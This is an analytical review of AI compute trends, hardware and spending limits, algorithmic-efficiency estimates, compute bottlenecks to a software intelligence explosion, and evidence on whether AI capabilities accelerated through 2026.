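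Price-performance can keep rising even if transistors stop getting cheaper, because they account for only a small part of a chip's price. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the chips' components, including memory and assembly, cost the four main designers roughly $53 billion that year. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, but they imply that production accounts for about a quarter of the price, and much of the rest is profit for the designers. Even if wafers were the whole production cost, a 50% rise in wafer prices would add only about 14% to the price of a chip.

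Designers have also found gains that don't depend on smaller transistors. They arrange circuits to suit the arithmetic of neural networks and use less precise numbers, since halving the bits per number roughly doubles the speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and little room remains to go lower. The 49% figure doesn't depend on lower precision, because Epoch AI weights each operation by its number of bits.

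Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI reports a gain of 40% a year, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. It also compares two Nvidia chips, and the one from 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the one from 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. Since efficiency and price-performance rise at about the same rate, a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it did before, and electricity use grows roughly in line with spending on chips.

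### How spending makes up the difference

Total computing power can grow much faster than the chips improve, because companies buy more of them. Epoch AI's figures on chip sales allow a simple check:

| | 2024 compared with 2023 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23 times | 1.91 times |
| Computing power bought | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |

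In 2024, spending tripled while chips hardly improved. In 2025, much better chips accounted for most of the growth in computing power. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending rose 16-fold and price-performance rose 2.5-fold, so spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that total computing power doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, a rate Cunningham and colleagues used for experimental compute. Emberson explained in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the estimate came from a trend in quarterly sales since 2022, so it included the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months, for the period since 2024. It found some signs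 of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. With price-performance rising 49% a year, 2.5-fold growth requires spending to rise about 70% a year.

Training compute has grown about five-fold a year, faster than the chip supply. This fits a 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs and a 1.49-fold annual rise in compute per dollar, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs.

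Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If training compute grows five-fold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest training run's share of the world's new computing power doubles every year. Companies have some room to devote more of their compute to training, because final training runs took up only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But if that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in a little over three years, leaving no compute for experiments. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

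The supply of computing power for AI workers has grown faster than these figures suggest, so hardware has hardly been slowing down for a company that wants to run as many AI researchers as possible. To generate each token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips (the amount of data they can move to and from memory per second) has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

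### Memory, power and construction

The fast memory in AI chips is their most expensive component, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it. Epoch AI considers memory supply perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant he had seen in 25 years. The scarcest input limits chip output, so more lithography machines don't help if memory is short.

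Electric power is the next constraint. By January 2026, AI chips equivalent to 15 million Nvidia H100s, the 2022 model used as the standard unit, needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI put the total power capacity of AI data centres at tens of gigawatts in late 2025. JP Morgan projects another 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. If AI starts from 30 gigawatts and gets all 122, its power supply would grow by about 38% a year. As chips become more efficient, computing power could then grow 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year, well below the present 2.5-fold. Growth could be faster if the starting figure is below 30 gigawatts.

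Construction time also limits growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to see the results of one step before paying for the next. With tenfold steps, computing power can grow at most tenfold a year if each step takes one year, 3.2-fold if it takes two, and 2.2-fold if it takes three. A data centre that draws a gigawatt now takes about two years to build.

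Projects under construction may already show the effect. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one before then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months. Local opposition could lengthen it further. Cunningham and colleagues note that protests stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

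### How long spending can keep growing

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital expenditure at the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, growth would depend on savings or outside investors. Arab News' *The AI bubble’s shaky math* notes that the companies compete for that money with the US government, which has a deficit of nearly 6% of GDP. Chips also lose their value within years, whereas railways lasted for decades.

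The economist Basil Halperin takes a longer view in "Running out of GDP", a paper that Cunningham and colleagues listed as forthcoming in September 2026. By their summary, productivity may not grow fast enough to support ever larger investments in AI research. Some arithmetic shows how soon this could matter. In the last quarter of 2025, AI chip sales ran at about $240 billion a year, or 0.8% of a US GDP of roughly $30 trillion. If chip spending rises 70% a year, it reaches about $2 trillion by late 2029, between 6 and 7% of today's GDP, and nearly three times that two years later. These figures exclude buildings and power stations. Wachter quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting infrastructure costs of a similar size, "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

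The economy could pay for this if AI made it much larger. Wachter calculates the growth that would justify current investment, and finds that productivity would soon have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the latest investments just to break even. Without such a boom, spending on chips eventually grows no faster than the economy. At 3% economic growth and the current trend in price-performance, computing power would then grow about 1.5-fold a year.

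The slowdown that matters most for AI has more to do with money than with transistor size. Chips have improved at a fairly steady rate on average. Companies have increased their computing power much faster than that by spending a rising share of the economy on chips, but that share can't rise indefinitely.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect on METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to Jones's model, with experimental compute as the only research input. If experiments and training runs keep their shares of the company's computing power, the growth rate of the time horizon is

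γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute increases by 1%, which they estimate at about 0.45. The 1 in the brackets represents the effect of larger training runs, and λ/β, the return to research, represents the effect of better algorithms that come from more experiments. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95, so the two effects contribute about equally. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

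The paper tests the first part of its theoretical model on language models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because members of a family share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. However, most time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. The paper describes the evidence as consistent with its theory but far from decisive.

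They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. On that forecast, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than the trend suggests. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would be delayed by one year, and one due five years later by five.

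The delay is shorter if staff count as a research input and keep growing, because halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If each increase in compute helps less than the last, as the flattening line may indicate, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues state that their model assumes no software intelligence explosion, so it forecasts what happens if experiments are the bottleneck. METR was more optimistic in its own paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected compute limits to slow progress somewhat and more investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown. It also thought AI would automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

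Recent data also fit the strict proportionality poorly. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. Growth in chip sales, however, has slowed since 2023. This is a reason to treat the dates with caution, though it doesn't refute the model, because leading companies may have increased their research compute faster than the industry as a whole.

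### Whether AI can speed up hardware

AI could ease the hardware slowdown by designing better chips, but the trends so far don't show a clear effect. Price-performance has risen faster since 2023 than over the longer record, but Epoch AI traces the increase to one change of chip generation. The two figures also measure different things, since one covers the chips that buyers chose and the other compares successive designs. Neither figure separates AI's contribution from that of human engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues leave modeling hardware research separately to future work.

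However good a chip design is, the manufacturer still has to test it, find room for it on production lines and buy enough memory. A design that needs a new process may have to wait years for a new factory. If design took up half the time between chip generations and AI reduced it to nothing, generations would come twice as fast, and price-performance would rise 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold. That is still less than half the rate at which training compute has been growing. To exceed 2.2-fold, AI would also have to speed up construction and manufacturing.

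Cheaper design could also bring a one-time gain by attracting competitors and cutting profits. If buyers paid only the production cost, a dollar would buy up to about 3.7 times as much computation, a gain that takes a little over three years at the current trend. Google already gets about two and a half times the average performance per dollar from one of the chips it designs, partly because it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

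### How much faster software would have to improve

Take the rates common in the literature, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. To keep that pace when compute slows, algorithmic efficiency has to grow by 13.5 divided by the growth in compute:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Required growth in algorithmic efficiency | Compared with the former logarithmic rate |
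|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (recent trend) | 3-fold | 1 times |
| 2.5-fold (in line with chip sales) | 5.4-fold | 1.5 times |
| 1.49-fold (better chips, no extra spending) | 9.1-fold | 2 times |
| none | 13.5-fold | 2.4 times |

If spending stops growing and computing power increases only through better chips, algorithms have to double in efficiency about every four months, instead of every seven and a half, to keep progress at its current pace. If they improve faster than that, progress accelerates despite the slower hardware growth. If their efficiency keeps tripling each year, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, and the best models gain about 10 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 17.

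Doubling the pace of software research is a smaller change than the eightfold increase that Davidson and Houlden give as their median estimate for full automation, but the higher pace has to last. With a return to research of 1, the central value that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithms that improve 9.1-fold a year require research effort to grow 9.1-fold a year too. If all of that growth came from better AI, each extra point on the index would have to raise research output by about 13%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raised it by 9% over the past two years. Self-sustaining acceleration would take 15%. On these numbers, AI does not yet help enough to offset a full stop in spending growth. It could do so shortly before the feedback loop became strong enough to accelerate by itself.

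The requirement is much higher if algorithms depend on experiments as heavily as Whitfill and colleagues assume. A slowdown in compute then also slows algorithmic progress, because fewer new chips mean fewer new experiments. When growth in compute falls from 4.5-fold to 1.49-fold a year, algorithmic progress falls from threefold to about 1.3-fold. AI would have to raise that lower logarithmic rate more than sevenfold to restore the old combined pace of compute and algorithms.

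## Whether better algorithms can stand in for more computing power

The effect of a hardware slowdown depends on whether algorithms can keep improving while running on existing chips. This is the main disagreement between sceptics and supporters of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### What the estimates measure

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They measure how much AI models have improved, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The simplest way is to pick a benchmark score and compare the training compute of models that reached it in different years. If a 2023 model took 10^24 operations to train and a 2025 model with the same score took 4 × 10^22, efficiency rose 25-fold in two years, or fivefold a year. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems, estimating performance from compute and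 release date.

The remainder includes everything the compute figure misses, such as better training data, practice on the benchmark and computation that outsiders failed to count. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows the problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute needed to train the larger model first. Distillation also doesn't let a developer go beyond the best model it has already trained.

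The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (range 5 to 14), a reduction of close to threefold a year. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also arrived at threefold a year. The study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index produced yearly estimates of 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method.

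The estimates differ partly in what they cover. The threefold figure from 2024 counts only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, while Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold is meant to also include everything developers do afterwards. Little public data exists on how much compute that later work takes, so the higher figure is mostly judgement.

The data are also sparse enough to produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Comparing only these two models would imply that algorithms improved fivefold in a month, a rate of 244-million-fold a year. The statistical models avoid this problem but rely on strong assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth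 rate as much as nine times too high.

Even so, Epoch AI thinks the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year, because different methods agree on this. The share of that fall that came from research is less certain. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year rather than threefold, the return to research roughly doubles, but only if research produced the gains.

### Methods that need scale

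The 2024 estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind this gain. They replaced features of a small transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, with older ones to see how much more compute it then needed.

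Most changes made less than a twofold difference in the computing power needed. Together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for other methods raised the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute to match a transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times at a higher level. The factor f(C) by which a new method cuts a compute budget of C without loss of performance was therefore rising with C. But the smaller improvements made to transformers since 2017 saved about the same fraction of compute at every size.

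Extending these curves to the budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |

The first two depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total when gains are measured logarithmically. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, the same inventions produced a gain of about 20-fold over the whole period, or around 31% a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for developers whose budgets kept growing. That 20-fold gain is also smaller than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law brings in a decade.

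Some measured progress may therefore be the same algorithm running on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model for each token. As compute grows, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, even if no one invents anything new. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the curves across five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for improvements that grow with scale in its own data and found almost none, although compute and release dates rise together in such data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

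The 88% could also reflect what researchers were looking for rather than what they could have found. Compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that would help at larger scale and to neglect the rest. If chips had stayed fixed, they might have found more ways to save computation at a given size. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't rule this out, because they test only methods that people chose to develop.

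Despite scale dependence, new inventions could still help a developer with a fixed stock of chips. One as good as the transformer would immediately deliver its whole advantage at today's scale. Old inventions, however, would stop automatically growing in value.

Finding the next algorithmic improvement is the harder problem. A key question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they don't, AI researchers can't find out what works without enormous experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Small tests could also miss methods that work well only in large models.

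At least one improvement found on small models has clearly transferred to larger ones. Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of the NanoGPT competition, where it cut training time by 21%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that developers have since used it for much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. We can't infer from one success how many other promising small-scale ideas failed to transfer.

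### More researchers, the same experiments

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost then raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ%. With equal weights on experimental compute K and research labour L, research output is

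F = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Now keep K at 1 and multiply the researchers by 100. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output becomes (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. More generally:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
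| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, software progress could speed up by at most about 30-fold. That would still compress a decade of progress into four months. But even a 16-fold increase in output takes about 14,000 times as many researchers, and getting closer to the limit takes far more.

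Long-run growth depends mainly on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, acceleration can sustain itself when λ is greater than β, as in Jones's model. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and growth can accelerate only if discoveries get easier over time (a negative β). In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

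*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Its 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that time, and the companies moved a larger share of their budgets into computing. This implies that computing power and staff are substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

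But a researcher may need a certain number of experiments near the size of the best models, and those models kept growing. If computation becomes half as expensive while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at that size costs five times as much. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The budget shift now has the opposite meaning, because companies spent more on experiments even as experiments got more expensive, as they would if researchers could do little without them. The estimate from this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

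The second estimate is weaker than it looks. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The first estimate only requires that the ratio stayed constant. But the second adjusts for training compute, so the assumed ratio fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance and leaves only headcount to explain. The result shows that companies didn't cut staff as staff became relatively more expensive, which is at best indirect evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

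The first estimate is fragile too. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculate compute prices another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, which is fair in one sense. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would let output rise about 300-fold before a shortage of compute stopped it, so how far σ lies below 1 matters as much as whether it is below 1.

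Better algorithms might also relieve the bottleneck directly. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, the same chips can support twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then double, so σ drops out and the condition is again that λ exceeds β. Whitfill and Wu don't count this gain, because they measure experiments against the largest training run, which benefits equally from the better algorithm. Their assumption is right if a company must test each idea with nearly as much compute as its largest run uses, but too pessimistic if tests on models of a fixed ability are informative enough.

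### What companies do with their chips

How a company splits its budget between staff and compute is another clue. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, making compute 59% of the total. The paper puts compute's share at about 75% after excluding non-research staff, adding stock pay and counting a broader range of research costs. Its central value is two-thirds.

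If the company spends efficiently and σ is close to 1, labour has a weight of one-third. Doubling the number of researchers on a fixed stock of chips would therefore raise research output by about 26%, and the return to research that matters for the loop is only a third of the historical one. Their estimate for OpenAI falls from about 0.95 to 0.32, and all their other estimates also fall below 1. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the OpenAI figure would still be only about 0.67. To reach 1, algorithms would have to improve more than thirtyfold a year. Davidson and Houlden's more optimistic model gives labour a weight of one-half and starts from a higher return.

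Experiments take up far more compute than the final training of released models, which used an estimated 10% or so of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. This estimate seems to conflict with the report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research. Both can be right if most of the training budget went to other runs, such as trial runs and training for models that OpenAI never released.

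The only figure available for internal coding agents is the 100-fold rise in six months that OpenAI reported, which doesn't show what share of research compute they now use. If their share rose from 0.01% to 1%, OpenAI has barely begun to use its chips to do researchers' work, but if it rose from 0.5% to 50%, agents already compete heavily with experiments for compute.

That competition will matter more as AI takes over research. Estimates that a company could run millions of AI researchers are based on using all its chips to run them, which leaves none for testing their ideas. If experiments have a weight of two-thirds and AI does all the labour, the company gets the most research by using two-thirds of its research chips for experiments and one-third to run AI researchers.

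### What agents find on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT competition comes close to a natural test of progress without more chips, because every entry must reach the same level of performance on eight H100s. The best time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. Many of the early gains came from methods developed elsewhere. Since January 2025 most ideas have been original, and contestants have cut the best time by a further 57%, more than doubling efficiency in about 15 months.

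METR (2026) estimated what this progress cost. Two leading contributors described the time they had spent on six improvements, and METR used an AI model to estimate the effort behind the others. Each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. One of the contributors said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute", and the two had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

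The cost per 1% hardly changed while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In Jones's terms, β was close to zero, so ideas were not getting noticeably harder to find. This is some of the best evidence that software can advance on fixed hardware, but METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Ideas are also unusually cheap to test on NanoGPT. Each takes less than two minutes to try, whereas some changes to a frontier model can be evaluated only after millions of dollars of computation.

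METR then compared people with AI agents using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. An agent achieves more than a person for the same money below that budget, and less above it. Six models started from a record set in March 2026, with 32 chips available at all times and up to $10,000 to spend over five days.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it vanished when METR repeated the measurements, because they had mistaken random variation for improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% and 50% of those gains, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 did find a better way to load data, which the maintainer liked. The horizons depend heavily on how much a 1% gain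 costs when people do the work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even horizons of a few thousand dollars are small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of labour people had put into the competition. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. Human contestants mostly used a single chip until the final tests, so the agents were using computation where people used judgement. METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste and that a better one would lower the cost without raising the final gain much.

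The starting point already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. The study also didn't test people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the newest models could change the results.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, explain the pattern with a model of apple picking. People can reach every apple on the tree, though slowly. Agents pick faster but reach only a fraction h of the apples. If x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples, the share left on the tree is

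h·e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h)·e^(−ax)

Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do, with a at 0.3 and b at 3. The shares picked are then:

| Budget | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 59.3% |

AI agents make more progress than people on the first unit of budget, but very little after that. One agent can match one person, but adding a second agent helps far less than adding a second person. Cunningham and Shetty very loosely estimate that in early 2026 agents could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck.

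In most models of self-improvement, better AI permanently raises the speed of research. In this one, each new AI model brings a jump in progress, which then returns to the human rate until a more capable model arrives. If new models arrive every few months, the jumps can still look like a smooth acceleration. The jumps will also be larger in some parts of AI development than in others. Cunningham and Shetty expect few easy gains in pre-training, because testing an idea at scale is slow and expensive, and more in cheap work such as improving the prompts and tools around a finished model.

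A runaway is also possible in this model. Agents can sustain progress without people if the improvements they find extend the next generation's reach enough to expose an even larger batch. Each doubling of the time horizon would have to produce more than one further doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which nobody knows. The model also leaves out limits on experiments, so a shortage of chips would make the condition harder to meet.

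### Better data instead of better algorithms

Much of what is counted as algorithmic progress may be progress in data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this, and Epoch AI finds the argument partly persuasive. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but the two designs aren't different enough to explain such a gap. The training data changed far more. Developers used to take text from the web almost as they found it. Now they filter it heavily and add AI-written text to teach particular skills. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

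Data could also explain why models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, which methods that depend on scale explain poorly. But data may not explain all of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and AI-written data still found very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although a tenfold gain has been claimed for one newer dataset.

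If people have to write and check the better data, their working hours limit the feedback loop even when AI does all the programming. Cunningham and colleagues treat this limit separately from the shortage of experiments. In the extended version of their model, chips for experiments help researchers improve algorithms, while data help turn algorithms into capable models. A shortage of data would therefore reduce c, the gain in capability from a more efficient algorithm, even if research itself went well.

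Davidson and Eth count training data as software that AI can improve. Ho and Whitfill describe how AI might filter and verify data, write more varied problems, and build the simulated tasks in which models practise and receive a score. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and less well for skills that can be judged only by people or from slow real-world results. Producing data also takes chips, so a company with a fixed stock would have to take them from experiments or from its AI researchers.

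### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and company statistics, and they propose controlled experiments instead. In one, researchers could train models with every combination of old and new data and old and new methods to separate the effects of data and algorithms, and see which change saves more compute. If data made most of the difference, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely, unless AI could also produce the data. If new methods did, the historical return to research would be a better guide to what AI researchers could achieve.

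Like Cunningham and colleagues, they would assign compute budgets to researchers at random. Small cuts would reveal little. With equal weights, halving compute reduces output to 67% if σ is 0.5 and to 73% if σ is 2, a difference that would be easy to miss among researchers of varying ability. Cutting compute by nine-tenths reduces output to 18% and 43% respectively. If output held up well under a large cut, AI researchers could still make substantial progress on existing chips, but if it collapsed, slower hardware growth would also slow progress in algorithms.

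Ho and Whitfill also ask how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, small experiments are enough, and compute is a weaker bottleneck than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. If the ranking of methods changes with the size of the run, a company has to test its best ideas near frontier scale, where each test uses a large share of its chips. Testing this directly requires training runs at frontier scale, which only a few companies can afford. A cheaper check is to look at whether past advances came mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few people wherever they worked.

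## What the record of AI progress to late 2026 shows

A feedback loop that is getting stronger should eventually affect the abilities of new models, even if nobody can measure the loop itself. On a logarithmic scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), steady exponential progress is a straight line. A single upward bend would mean that something sped progress up once. Self-sustaining acceleration would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper, but so could faster growth in spending.

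### The bend in 2024

Researchers compared these shapes with the data in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). They used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another they built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. They then fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as the time in years:

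| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, then a new steady rate |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two that meet at a date the data pick | A bend, if there is one |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed amount |
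| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Yearly gains that grow as fast as p dictates |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

"Reasoning models" work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024.

A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the researchers judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted it to the scores of the earliest models only, compared its predictions with the scores of later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated this. They ranked the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the following six months. They also checked whether leaving out individual models changed the ranking. Their overall conclusions were the same whether they counted only record-setting models,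 only the main numbered releases, or the best score available on each day.

Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across those three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But several continuously steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the study is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up only once.

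The timing suggests that the cause was a change in how developers trained and ran models, and had little to do with AI doing research. Within a few months, developers began to use more computation for each answer, put more effort into reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score) and had models write out their reasoning. People could have made all of these changes without AI's help.

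WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because a model gets only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The index also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

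The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace will probably not last beyond 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will take up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets by then. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the compute used to train a model, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers could therefore expand reinforcement learning much faster than their supply of chips, but only for a few years.

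### The public measures since then

Since 2024 the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the start and end dates. It rose 13.4 points in the 11 months between o1-mini and GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the 10 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year in both periods. So the index's rate of growth changed in 2024 and had not changed again by June 2026.

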